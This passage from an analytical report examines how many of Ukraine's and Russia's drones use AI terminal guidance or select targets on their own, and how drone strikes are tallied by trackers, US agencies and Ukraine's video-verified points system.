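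The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives the largest figure, a capacity of more than 8 million FPV drones a year across more than 160 companies. Capacity is what factories could make if they had enough money, parts and orders. Dividing by capacity instead of deliveries would give an autonomous share for 2025 less than half as large.

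The firmest public figure for the top number in 2025 is an order for guidance kits. In July 2025 the American company Auterion announced that it would provide 33,000 of them for Ukrainian drones under a $50 million Pentagon contract. According to Reuters, the kits let a drone that a person flies by hand track and hit a target by itself from up to a kilometre away. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told The Kyiv Independent that the company had previously shipped thousands, and the newspaper described the new order as a tenfold increase. If Ukraine fitted all 33,000 to FPV drones in 2025, that order alone would cover

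33,000 ÷ 3,000,000 = 1.1%

of the FPV drones delivered that year, already more than twice the famous 0.5%.

The contract comes to about $1,500 a kit, although the price may include support and software. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100. At that price, Ukrainian units could have bought far more local modules than Auterion kits, but the local makers' sales are mostly unknown. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian military units use The Fourth Law's own guided drone. That count includes any unit that uses the drone, whether it has tried ten or flies hundreds a month.

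Kits can also be counted twice. Janes reports that workers in Germany build Auterion's module, the Skynode S, into a Ukrainian FPV drone called the Shrike. Adding deliveries of kits to deliveries of guided Shrikes could count the same module twice. Delivery counts also include kits that are in warehouses and have never guided a drone.

### Doubts in 2025 and reports of wide use in 2026

The Institute for the Study of War concluded in early June 2025, based partly on accounts from manufacturers and soldiers who had tried the technology, that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones on the battlefield at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, called the technology "raw" and said it worked poorly on the small drones used along the front. He said terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters had trouble with moving targets,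 and their cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. A Ukrainian company commander said his side was concentrating on fibre-optic drones instead.

This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's report that software could recognise targets at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Some of the difference may come from the drones, because a large drone with a good camera can recognise a vehicle from much further away than a cheap quadcopter. Some may also come from the sources, since companies selling the software had reasons to describe its best results. The manufacturer who complained had less reason to exaggerate the problems of a product he was trying to make work, so his account deserves some weight for FPV drones in early 2025. In late 2025, OSW still thought the technology needed more development before armies could deploy it widely.

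Litnarovych (2026), citing the British military broadcaster Forces News, wrote in May that Ukraine was rapidly expanding its use of AI and that its drones used machine vision in the last several hundred metres of an attack. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dated the first large-scale use of this kind of software on FPV drones to 2025. Fixed-wing middle-strike drones with similar software followed, and from spring 2026 they were hitting Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

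Axe's article calls these drones autonomous in its subtitle, but the software it describes is terminal guidance. NPR's reporters saw the same division of work between pilot and software at a test site in central Ukraine in October 2026. The pilot flew the drone, selected a moving car and let go of the control stick once the software had locked on.

"Everywhere" is also compatible with a small share. Axe writes that Ukraine makes millions of FPV drones a year but only tens of thousands of middle-strike drones. If it made 3 million FPV drones and 50,000 middle-strike drones, all of the latter with guidance, then however much damage the middle-strike drones did to Russian convoys, they would be about 1.6% of the total.

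Strike videos can make the share of drones with guidance look larger than it is, because armies usually publish hits. If a tenth of launched drones have guidance and CSIS's higher success rates for guided drones hold, those drones make more than a third of the hits. Someone who found guidance in 36 of 100 strike videos and took that as the share of all launched drones would overestimate it by a factor of almost four.

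The share of drones guided by cable gives a rough upper limit on the share with terminal guidance, because a drone with a working cable has little need for software to finish the attack. In September 2026 Vivdych put the cable-guided share of the National Guard's drones at 70%. If none of those carried such software, at most 30% of its drones could have had terminal guidance. The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, and the rest may rely on cables much less. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the cable-guided share in April at 32% for Ukraine and 24% for Russia, without giving a source. On the same assumption, the limits would be 68% and 76%. The real shares could be far below these limits, since many radio-controlled drones have no terminal guidance.

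On this evidence, the Ukrainian share probably rose well above 0.5% between 2024 and late 2026, but nobody has published a count that shows how far.

### Ukraine's tests of drones that select targets

Ukrainian officials have announced tests of autonomous target selection without saying how many drones took part. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, announced that a new "mothership" drone had been tested on the battlefield. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Fedorov said it could find, identify and strike targets such as aircraft and air-defence systems up to 300 kilometres away, using two FPV drones that it carried. The institute judged the drone's real effectiveness and autonomy unclear.

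OSW reported in late 2025 that Ukraine had begun initial tests of drones that could detect and attack vehicles by themselves, though a person at a command post still decided whether to strike. Kramer reports that by late July 2026 Fedorov was describing the test of an entirely autonomous system. These statements are evidence that at least one drone could select a target, but weaker evidence that any drone killed someone without a person's approval.

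Some announcements make drones sound more autonomous than they are. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports a combat test in which an AI-driven interceptor drone shot down a Russian Shahed, with 95% of the engagement automated. That figure describes the steps in one attack, from launch to destruction, so it can't be used to estimate the share of drones that are autonomous. According to the headline, a person still clicked. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi north of Kharkiv, Ukrainian forces carried out what CSIS calls their first fully unmanned operation, using dozens of ground vehicles and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered all of the machines remotely.

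Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that the kind of software his company makes can let a drone navigate, choose a target or fly to one without a human. The head of the company's test team insisted that people select the targets, which can be true even of a drone whose software is able to choose them.

### A range for Ukraine in 2025

An estimate for 2025 can start from the 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine's military received. This leaves out bombers, long-range drones and interceptors, and it assumes that all 3 million were armed.

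For terminal guidance, the low estimate counts only Auterion's 33,000 kits and assumes that Ukraine received and fitted all of them in 2025. The high estimate of 330,000 assumes that nine other suppliers each matched Auterion, though the number of suppliers is a guess. Bondar estimated that the military wanted half of all the drones it bought to have terminal guidance. The high estimate is well below that because reaching half would have taken about 45 suppliers of Auterion's size, and the Institute for the Study of War and OSW both described the technology as immature that year.

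The low estimate of drones that could select a target counts only test drones, at an assumed rate of one a day. The high estimate assumes that all 330,000 guided drones had recognition software that a developer could connect directly to the target lock. The high estimate is generous, because some modules only follow a patch of the picture that the pilot has marked.

The low estimate for drones that did select a target is zero, which assumes that a person approved every attack in the tests. The high estimate assumes that software chose the target in all 365.

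| Definition | Low | High | Share of 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any terminal guidance | 33,000 | 330,000 | 1.1% to 11% |
| Autonomous target selection possible | 365 | 330,000 | 0.01% to 11% |
| Autonomous target selection used | 0 | 365 | 0% to 0.01% |

The second row is the most uncertain. Its high estimate is about 900 times its low one, mainly because outsiders can't inspect the software. The third row is less uncertain than it looks, because even if Ukraine had run ten such attacks a day, the share would only be about 0.1%.

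Dividing by all 4.5 million drones that OSW expected Ukraine to make would cut every share by a third, putting terminal guidance at 0.7% to 7.3%. Counting hits instead of drones would raise the shares. At the midpoints of CSIS's hit rates, terminal guidance would go from 1.1% to 11% of drones to roughly 5% to 38% of hits.

One rough check is possible. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026) gives an official total of 819,737 video-confirmed strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025, which is 27 for every 100 FPV drones delivered. If ordinary drones hit 15% of the time and guided ones 75%, then

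share with guidance = (0.27 − 0.15) ÷ (0.75 − 0.15) = 20%.

That is above the range in the table, but the method probably gives too high a figure. Bombers can return and strike again, so FPV drones didn't make all of the hits, and cable-guided drones probably hit more than 15% of the time. Drones still in storage at the end of the year bias the result downward. The check can't determine the share, but it makes a figure near the bottom of the range look somewhat less likely.

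### Russia

The denominator for Russia's autonomous share comes mostly from Ukraine. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff said in April that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, which implies about 4 million in 2025. The General Staff has reason to emphasise the threat, since Ukraine depends on foreign help to meet it.

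The same article also gives a ratio of strike drones on the battlefield of 1.3 to 1 in Ukraine's favour, which suggests a lower Russian total. If that ratio held in 2025 and Ukraine used all 3 million FPV drones it received, Russia would have used about 2.3 million. Both figures may be right, because Russia could have made 4 million and stored or lost the rest.

The number of autonomous drones is in one respect easier to estimate for Russia than for Ukraine. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic terminal guidance by default, so a count of these Molniyas is also a count of drones with the software. In September 2025, Russia launched about 2,200 drones of one version, the Molniya-2, and roughly 400 Lancets. Both figures appear to come from a Russian news site. The crude Molniya originally cost about $300, against about $50,000 for the more sophisticated Lancet,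 which helps explain the difference in launches.

If Russia made 4 million FPV drones in 2025, it made about 333,000 in an average month. Treating the Molniya-2 and the Lancet as additional to that total gives

2,600 ÷ (333,000 + 2,600) ≈ 0.8%.

This is probably too low for terminal guidance as a whole. It leaves out the older Molniya-1, ordinary FPV drones with add-on software, and the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with a homing system. Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik in May 2025. The add-on software includes Ploshchad, a machine-vision guidance tool that Bondar lists among systems used in combat, but there is no public figure for how many drones carry it.

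The calculation also counts drones that had the software even if it didn't fly the attack. A Molniya pilot with a good radio signal can steer all the way to the target, and a Lancet operator can leave the software off. Counting only the attacks that the software finished would give a lower figure, but only flight records could supply it.

A monthly total of Molniya launches would also include any drones that selected their own targets, as the ones that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 reportedly did.

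The Institute for the Study of War relayed reports from May 2025 that Russia was launching groups of two to six drones that may select their own targets, for a total of 30 to 50 drones a day. The drone it described matches the V2U. At that rate, Russia would have launched about 11,000 to 18,000 in a year, or roughly 0.3% to 0.5% of 4 million drones. This is close to the well-known Ukrainian figure for 2024, but that figure is for drones that had AI assistance and whose targets were chosen by people.

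The institute reported those launches in the same paper that concluded neither side was using AI drones at scale. Fifty launches a day is a lot for an experimental weapon but very few compared with thousands of FPV drones, and there is no evidence that the rate lasted. The V2Us recovered that summer still had modems, so the 0.3% to 0.5% is better read as the share of drones that could select targets than the share that did. In August 2026, Kramer was still describing Russia's use of self-targeting drones as testing.

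Bondar counts 705 AI-relevant components recovered from Russian unmanned systems, including processors, memory and sensors. This count can't be converted into a number of autonomous drones, because one drone can contain several of these components, a reconnaissance drone can contain as many as an armed one, and a processor can be used for navigation as well as targeting. The count is useful for tracing suppliers, and Bondar finds that more than half of the components came from companies with headquarters in the United States.

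### The United States and China

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within about two years. That figure was a goal, and it included systems other than aircraft. A drone could count towards it without selecting its own targets, for example if it followed a route by itself while a person chose what to attack.

LUCAS is a low-cost American one-way attack drone that resembles the Shahed. A stock of ten thousand could add ten thousand autonomous weapons or none, depending on their software, which a production total would not show.

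China does not publish how many armed drones its forces hold. Ukraine's imports of light Chinese drones show that Chinese factories can make them in very large numbers, but not how many the Chinese military has armed or what software those drones run.

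## How drone strikes are counted

Counts of drone strikes are more common than counts of autonomous drones because people often report or film strikes, while outsiders cannot see the drones in an army's warehouses. Researchers outside the armed forces count strikes from news reports, as several groups did for American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. Ukraine counts its own strikes by checking video that its drone units upload.

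### From news reports to a list

The best-known lists of American strikes come from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom; New America, a Washington think tank; and the Long War Journal, an American website that follows jihadist groups. They had little official information to work from. The CIA did not comment on its drone campaign in Pakistan, and Pakistan's government published no death toll.

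The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Our methodology* describes the procedure in the most detail. For each reported attack, the Bureau's journalists looked for the time, the place and the likely target, gave the attack a code number and wrote a short account with links to the sources. Most sources were press reports in English, with some in Urdu, Pashto, Dari or Arabic. The team also used leaked intelligence reports, court filings and its own field investigations in Pakistan. It ignored casualty figures from one Pakistani newspaper and kept the broadcaster Press TV's reports of strikes in Somalia in a separate file, because it found neither credible.

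New America relied only on a fixed group of news organisations. The political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes the list, which includes three large American newspapers, the Associated Press, Reuters, Agence France-Presse, four English-language Pakistani newspapers and Geo TV. Long War Journal's *Pakistan Strikes* names Dawn, Geo News, The News, Agence France-Presse and Reuters among its sources, and adds the site's own reporting. All three lists therefore depended heavily on the same newsrooms.

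*Counting Drone Strike Deaths*, a Columbia Law School study (Grut and Shah, 2012), found that a few journalists supplied several news agencies at once. Foreign reporters generally could not enter the tribal areas, and the local journalists they relied on often could not reach the strike site either, so their reports quoted a handful of officials. Five articles about one strike could all rely on the same unnamed official.

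The compilers also had to decide who had carried out each attack. In Yemen, the CIA, American special forces, the Yemeni air force and the coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all carried out strikes. The Bureau called a drone strike there "confirmed" if an American source or a named senior Yemeni source acknowledged it, or if three different types of local source, such as officials, tribesmen and eyewitnesses, reported it. It called the rest "possible". In Pakistan, if only one source reported an incident and it might not have been a drone strike, the Bureau kept it in the timeline but left it out of the casualty totals.

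Drone strikes in Somalia have become harder to attribute as more countries fly armed drones there. *An alleged Turkish strike in Somalia emphasizes the challenge of tracking strikes* (Sterman, 2024) describes a drone strike outside Mogadishu in March 2024 that reportedly killed more than 20 people. Security sources told the Washington Post that the drone was Turkish. US Africa Command, which runs American strikes in Somalia, said it was not responsible, and the Somali government described an operation by its own forces with international support. A list of American strikes leaves this attack out, but anyone counting all drone strikes in Somalia has to choose one of these accounts.

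### What makes one strike

The Bureau counted a single missile, or several fired at one location within a short time, as one strike. It counted missiles as separate strikes if they landed more than an hour or more than a couple of miles apart.

US Africa Command counts each target as one strike, however many munitions hit it, according to New America's *How Many Strikes Has AFRICOM Declared in Somalia in 2025?* (2025). For example, the command recorded an attack on the Islamic State's Somali branch on 1 February 2025 as one strike, although it involved several planes and munitions.

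The two rules can give different totals for the same events. If a drone hits three trucks, half a mile apart, within ten minutes, the Bureau would count one strike and the command would probably count three. If a drone hits one house at noon and again at two o'clock, the Bureau would count two strikes, while the command could count one because the target was the same.

Some attacks are also not counted as strikes. New America's *How Many People Does the U.S. Assess it Killed in Somalia* mentions a January 2023 operation that killed Bilal al-Sudani. The US government acknowledged the operation but does not class it as a strike. In the same month, Africa Command announced one strike that consisted of two "engagements".

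ACLED, a nonprofit that records political violence across most of the world, generally counts all the attacks that one side makes on another in one place on one day as a single event. It also puts drone strikes and strikes by crewed aircraft in the same category. Its totals for a busy front line are therefore much lower than the number of attacks, and no one can turn them into a count of drones.

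### Ranges and corrections

Reports of the same strike often give different death tolls. For each strike, the Bureau recorded the lowest and highest credible figures, then added up the low and high figures separately. A Bureau researcher explains in Exposing the Invisible's *Alice* that if one report gives seven deaths and another nine, the range for that strike is small, but over the whole Pakistan campaign the ranges had added up to between 2,500 and 3,500 deaths.

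The range overstates the uncertainty from random errors. The true total would be 2,500 only if the lowest report were right every time. If the errors were random, they would partly cancel out, and the true total would probably lie well inside the range. But the range does not allow for errors that all point the same way, or for strikes that nobody reported, so the true total could also lie outside it.

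When a death toll rose because people died of their injuries, or fell as rescuers finished their work, the Bureau used the later number. The Long War Journal gave a single figure for each strike. Its editor, Bill Roggio, told Grut and Shah that when reports disagreed, he chose the figure he considered most reliable.

Grut and Shah re-counted every reported strike in Pakistan in 2011 using the sources the three organisations had listed. They traced the differences between the lists to four causes. The organisations used different numbers of news reports. Only the Bureau used its own field research and legal documents. New America and the Long War Journal did not always replace early figures with later ones. All three sometimes left out a number that appeared in one of their own sources.

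The effect on total deaths was small compared with the effect on civilian deaths, for which New America's minimum for the year was 3 and the Bureau's was 68. During the research, the Bureau and the Columbia team each corrected some of their own records. New America declined to discuss the findings but changed a number of its strike records soon after receiving them. Anyone quoting one of these totals should therefore give the date they looked it up.

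### The official figures of July 2016

On 1 July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published its own totals in *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities*. The summary covers attacks outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from President Obama's inauguration on 20 January 2009 to the end of 2015. It gives 473 strikes, with 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants killed.

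The same day, *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data* (Zenko, 2016) estimated that there were about 528 strikes under Obama, from averages of the three organisations' figures. *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2016) compared death counts.

| Source | Period | Strikes | People killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI | January 2009 to December 2015 | 473 | 2,436 to 2,697 |
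| Bureau | January 2009 to December 2015 | Not given in the comparison | At least 2,753 |
| Zenko, from the three trackers | January 2009 to 1 July 2016 | About 528 | Not given separately for Obama |

The gap in strikes is 55, but Zenko's period is six months longer. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) gives 53 strikes for the whole of 2016. If the United States spread them evenly over the year, about 26 happened in the first half, and the remaining gap is

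55 − 26 = 29 strikes,

or about 6% of the official total.

Different rules for what counts as one strike, or for which attacks to include, could account for a difference of that size in either direction. The official number covers raids by special forces and strikes by crewed aircraft as well as drones, according to Long War Journal's *US government releases data on 'counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities'* (2016). That would make it higher than a count of drone strikes alone. The trackers may have attributed some Saudi or Yemeni attacks to the United States, which would raise their counts. ODNI gave no dates, places or countries for its strikes, so nobody outside the government can match them with the trackers' records and find out which explanation is right.

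The death totals are also close, with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's minimum 13% above the official one. For 2016, the Bureau recorded 362 to 507 deaths, a range that includes the official figure of 431 to 441 combatants. The large disagreement is over civilian deaths, which the Bureau put at 380 to 801 for 2009–2015.

ODNI said the disagreement arose because the government had intelligence about who the dead were and watched sites before and after strikes, and because armed groups planted false stories in local media. These reasons concern the identity of the dead, so they don't explain the gap in the number of strikes. ODNI's reviewers also considered press and NGO reports when they assessed strikes, so the official figures are not fully independent of the trackers' sources, and the agreement on total deaths is weaker support for either side than it looks.

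### What the United States has published since 2019

The July 2016 release followed an executive order that required new figures every year. The January 2017 release, which covered 2016, appears to have been the last. President Trump revoked the reporting requirement in March 2019. A spokesperson quoted by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism said the requirement was based on "Obama era" counterterrorism policies, many of which the new administration had dropped.

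Other official sources had already begun to release less information. By the end of 2017 the Bureau no longer received monthly reports on air strikes in Afghanistan. According to Long War Journal's *US airstrikes in the Long War*, US Central Command stopped issuing statements on individual strikes in Yemen and gave an estimate of "more than 100 strikes" as of September 2017.

The Bureau then stopped counting. Airwars, a British organisation that monitors civilian harm from air strikes, keeps the records. *The Covert Drone Wars Archive*, published by Airwars, dates the project to 2010–2019. Airwars also rebuilt the list for Somalia. It located every action since 2007 that the US military had declared or others had alleged, and let users separate "declared" from "possible" actions and air from ground ones. An article on Somaliland Current reports that Airwars found 204 declared attacks, or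 280 including unconfirmed ones. The declared total was 40% higher than the Bureau's, which implies that the Bureau had counted about 146. This is a large correction to a list that careful researchers had kept for years, and it covers only attacks that the United States admitted.

In 2026, Somalia is the best place to see what remains of official American reporting on strikes, because Africa Command still announces them there and gives yearly totals when reporters ask. Sampson (2026), in Army Times, obtained figures of 10 strikes for 2024, 124 for 2025 and 49 for the first three months of 2026. The trackers' counts for 2025 are close to the official one.

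| Who counted | Period | Strikes in Somalia |
|---|---|---|
| US Africa Command | 2025 | 124 |
| Antiwar.com | 2025 | At least 128 |
| Long War Journal | 2025 | 132 |
| New America | 20 January to mid-December 2025 | At least 111 |

*US Launches Airstrike in Somalia During Helicopter Raid Against al-Shabaab* (2026) gives a total of 128 strikes, Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) gives 132, and New America's *US Dramatically Escalates Air Strikes on Somalia Under Trump This Year* (2025) gives 111. The trackers agree as much as they do largely because they all follow the command's press releases. When a release mentions "airstrikes" without a number, each tracker has to guess or ask. By July 2026 the Long War Journal had counted at least 74 more strikes. It warned that its totals may be too low because some releases no longer name the area.

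The command now releases almost no information about the results of its strikes. In spring 2025 it said it was "temporarily refraining from publishing casualty estimates" while the new administration settled its policy, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). It later stopped answering questions about death tolls too. Its answers had previously supplied useful figures. For example, New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* (2025) reports that the command, when asked, said its three strikes of 20 February 2025 had killed no enemies.

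The command also declines to say which units and aircraft took part, so outsiders often can't tell a drone strike from a strike by a crewed plane. New America's Somalia database, which Small Wars Journal's *Somalia's Endless War* (2026) describes, combines air strikes, drone strikes and ground raids. The data therefore don't support headlines that report one of these totals as a number of "drone strikes".

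### Estimating the strikes on neither list

Researchers can use two incomplete lists to estimate how many items are missing from both. Biologists count animals this way by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking how many marked animals appear in a second catch.

Suppose one organisation lists 200 strikes, another lists 150, and 100 strikes are on both. The first organisation found 100 of the second one's 150 strikes, or two-thirds. If it found two-thirds of all strikes, then its 200 strikes are two-thirds of the total, and

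total = 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300.

The two lists together contain 200 + 150 − 100 = 250 different strikes, so an estimated 50 strikes are on neither list.

The calculation assumes that a strike's place on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. Lists built from the same news reports break that assumption. Suppose the true number of strikes is 500. Reporters heard about 300 of them, and the other 200 hit remote places from which no news came out. The first organisation found 200 of the 300 reported strikes, the second found 150, and each missed the rest by chance. The expected overlap is then

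200 × 150 ÷ 300 = 100,

exactly as before, and the formula again gives 300. That is the right number of reported strikes, but the true total is 500, and 250 strikes are on neither list. The formula has no way to detect strikes that neither organisation could have heard about.

Copying between lists lowers the estimate further. The Bureau checked its records against the lists of New America and the Long War Journal. If the second organisation had copied 25 of its 150 entries from the first, instead of finding 25 others itself, the two lists would share 125 strikes. The estimate would then fall to 240, fewer than the 250 strikes on the two lists before the copying.

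Other mistakes make the estimate too high. Two lists may give different village names or dates for the same strike. If a researcher therefore fails to match 20 of the 100 shared strikes, the overlap falls to 80 and the estimate rises to 375. Including strikes that never happened, or that another country carried out, also raises the estimate.

The Bureau said it had "notably undercounted" American air attacks in Afghanistan, because journalists never heard about most of them or had no time to cover them. A good second list would come from a source that does not depend on the press, such as military flight records. The American totals of 2016 would have served if they had listed each strike with its date and place, which are needed to work out the overlap between the lists.

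### Ukraine's points system

Ukraine has the opposite problem. Its government has a huge list of strikes, with video of each, but outsiders see only the totals.

The list comes from the Army of Drones Bonus programme, usually called e-points, which Mykhailo Fedorov started in 2023. Drone units earn points for hits and exchange them for equipment. A claim typically includes two clips. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a claim in which the attacking drone's video shows a soldier raising his hands above his head and starting to run before the video cuts out. The second clip, from a surveillance drone, shows his body lying in a field.

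The unit records the result in DELTA, the army's digital command system. Staff of the Innovation Development Fund, a body under Ukraine's digital ministry, check the video, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes*. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, says Brave1, the state's defence technology agency, verifies hits and assigns points. Units then spend their points in Brave1's online market, which sells drones and jamming equipment.

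The checkers sort strikes into two categories, "hit and destroyed," one of them told the BBC, and each earns a different number of points. According to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, his team goes through thousands of hits a day, and hidden artillery is the hardest to judge.

The government changes the point values to influence which targets units pursue. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported in August that units earned only 8 points for destroying a tank and 25 for an enemy drone pilot. By January 2026, Kyiv Post reported, they earned 40 for a tank, 12 for killing an infantry soldier, 8 for wounding one, and 120 for capturing a soldier with a drone's help.

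### What 819,737 hits means

Fedorov, then defence minister, announced in January 2026 that Ukrainian FPV and bomber drones had made 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025. Officials and journalists have described this figure differently. The President of Ukraine (2026) said drones had "struck nearly 820,000 targets". The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026), refers to 820,000 "reports" on the results of engagements. Army Technology (2026) wrote that the strikes had "eliminated" Russian military targets.

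"Reports" is the safest word for these counts. Most FPV hits do not destroy a vehicle, so drones often hit the same target more than once, and there are fewer targets than hits. If a truck takes one hit that stops it and two more that burn it, the unit may have three clips of one truck. If the average target took two hits, 819,737 hits would mean about 410,000 targets. Two units can also film the same wreck from different angles, and a checker would have to compare place, time and picture to notice the duplicate.

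Kyiv Post's breakdown of the total supports this caution. It lists more than 240,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded, 29,000 heavy weapons and 62,000 lighter items knocked out or severely damaged, and 32,000 drones shot down:

240,000 + 29,000 + 62,000 + 32,000 = 363,000.

That leaves about 457,000 hits, or 56% of the total. They may include hits on dugouts, buildings and antennas, repeat hits, and hits that did less damage. The word "eliminated" is wrong for many of them. Earlier DELTA figures also combined different outcomes. Haladei (2025), in *Ukrainian DELTA system has verified over 130,000 Russian targets hit*, reports that the 130,000 targets recorded in roughly the first two months after the system's full introduction were "destroyed, damaged or killed".

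The count of people has a similar weakness. The published totals put "killed or seriously wounded" in one category, while the points list separates the two. A man lying still on a surveillance video may be dead or wounded, and the unit earns 50% more points if the checker accepts that he is dead.

### Claims, incentives and missing video

Units have a reason to claim as much as they can, since more points mean more drones. The system has some protection against false claims, because units have to provide video and the people who judge it belong to a separate organisation and gain nothing if one brigade overtakes another. A unit that invented a strike would have to fake a clip that matched the time and place in DELTA.

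The checkers' institutions are less neutral about the total, because a large one helps to justify the programme. Fedorov started the programme, ran the digital ministry that oversees the checking, and later announced the results as defence minister. No outside body appears to have audited a sample of the videos, and the government has not published the material needed for an audit. DELTA's 130,000 hits in a little over two months come to roughly 60,000 a month, close to the monthly average of about 68,000 from the yearly total. But both official figures come from the same database, so they would be close even if the checkers were too generous.

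The workload is also a concern. In June 2026, according to the ministry, troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes, over 6,600 a day. If a checker needed three minutes for each,

6,600 × 3 minutes = 19,800 minutes = 330 hours,

which is a full day's work for about 41 people. That is possible, but it leaves little time for doubtful cases.

Incentives can change what units report as well as what they do. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (2026) says raising the points for hitting Russian soldiers brought measurable improvements. Some of the improvement may have come from crews choosing soldiers over vehicles, and some from crews taking more trouble to film and upload attacks they would have made anyway. The total alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

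Missing video, by contrast, leads to undercounting. An FPV drone's picture usually ends at impact, so another drone has to be overhead to film the result. Fog, darkness, jamming or a shortage of surveillance drones can leave a real hit without proof. Attacks with terminal guidance are especially likely to go uncounted, because the software is most useful when the drone has lost its link to the pilot, whose recording then stops before impact.

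Suppose pilots make 100 hits through fibre-optic cables and have usable proof of 90, while guided drones make 100 hits after losing their links and their units have proof of 50. Guided drones then account for 50 of the 140 confirmed hits, or 36%, although they made half of all the hits. Guided drones also hit more often, so their share of hits is larger than their share of launches. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody can say which is larger without knowing how often each kind of attack produces proof.

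### More than 800,000 hits in under six months

On 22 June 2026 Fedorov announced that drone units had struck more than 800,000 verified targets since the start of the year and killed or seriously wounded about 167,000 Russian soldiers (Glavnoe, *Fedorov*, 2026). The target count works out to about 4,600 hits a day, up from about 2,250 in 2025.

Ukraine launched more drones in 2026, but the way hits were counted also changed. Nearly 95% of drone units had joined the points programme by spring, and when a unit joined late, the count began to include hits that would previously have gone unrecorded. The ministry also began awarding points for army aviation, snipers and the mobile teams that shoot down Shaheds. Fedorov's 800,000 refers to drone units, so it should not include sniper hits, but comparing later totals with those for 2025 requires knowing which activities each one covers.

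The number of casualties did not rise in step with the number of hits.

| Period | Targets hit | Soldiers killed or seriously wounded | Casualties per 100 hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 819,737 | Over 240,000 | 29 |
| March 2026 | Over 151,200 | Over 35,300 | 23 |
| May 2026 | Over 181,000 | 31,530 | 17 |

Fedorov called May the most productive month of the year so far. It had the most targets hit, about 20% more than March, but about 11% fewer casualties than March. Units may have hit more equipment, buildings and drones in May, or needed more hits for each casualty. Either way, a doubling of hits is poor evidence that drones did twice as much damage.

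### The claim that drones make over 90% of strikes

The June announcement also put drones' share at more than 90%, but reports differ on what it was a share of. Glavnoe's English version says all strikes on the enemy. Эксперт-Центр's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили понад 800 тисяч цілей ворога* (2026) says all hits by fire, at the front and in the rear, and RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026) says all Russian losses. In January the president had said that drones destroyed more than 80% of targets. By September Fedorov, who had left office, was saying that they accounted for 95% of battlefield strikes, according to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026).

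Shares of hits, munitions fired and losses are different quantities. An artillery barrage may use hundreds of shells and hit nothing, so drones could make 95% of hits while accounting for a small share of the munitions fired. Calculating a share of losses would also require counting soldiers killed by mines, rifles and bombs. The rise from 80% to 95% within nine months may reflect a real change on the battlefield, a change in the wording, or both.

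The percentage is also biased if officials work it out from confirmed video. A drone carries a camera and a shell doesn't. Suppose drones make 700 hits and all other weapons make 300, and that units can document 95% of the drone hits but only 25% of the others. The confirmed list contains 665 drone hits and 75 others, and the drones' share is

665 ÷ (665 + 75) = 90%,

when the true share is 70%. The points programme probably widened this difference, since for most of its history it rewarded only drone units for uploading video. None of this shows that the real share is 70%. Drones clearly cause most of the damage along the front, and officers on the ground say so too. But the official percentage is better read as the drones' share of documented hits.

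### What Russia publishes

Russia does not seem to publish a comparable count of its own drone hits. Its defence ministry regularly makes claims about the Ukrainian equipment and drones its forces have destroyed, but without footage to verify the totals. Russian units also post videos of selected strikes. Ukrainian officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that their programme is the only one of its kind in the world.

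Most public numbers about Russian drone attacks therefore come from Ukraine, whose air force reports how many long-range drones arrive and how many it stops, and sorts them by what it can observe. Rozouvan (2026), in *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*, quotes an air force spokesman who said in August 2026 that up to two-thirds of the drones in some attacks had jet engines, and that Russia had used five times as many of them in July as in June. An industry official told Janes that it was hard to identify the exact jet model unless the drone was shot down. Identifying a drone's software in flight would be even harder.

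### Whether any tally records autonomy

None of the published tallies appears to record how autonomous the drone was. The Bureau's Pakistan spreadsheet has columns for the date, place and casualties. Its compilers didn't need a column for how the drone was controlled, because crews flew the Predators and Reapers remotely. Airwars distinguishes air actions from ground actions, and declared actions from possible ones. US Africa Command no longer identifies the aircraft.

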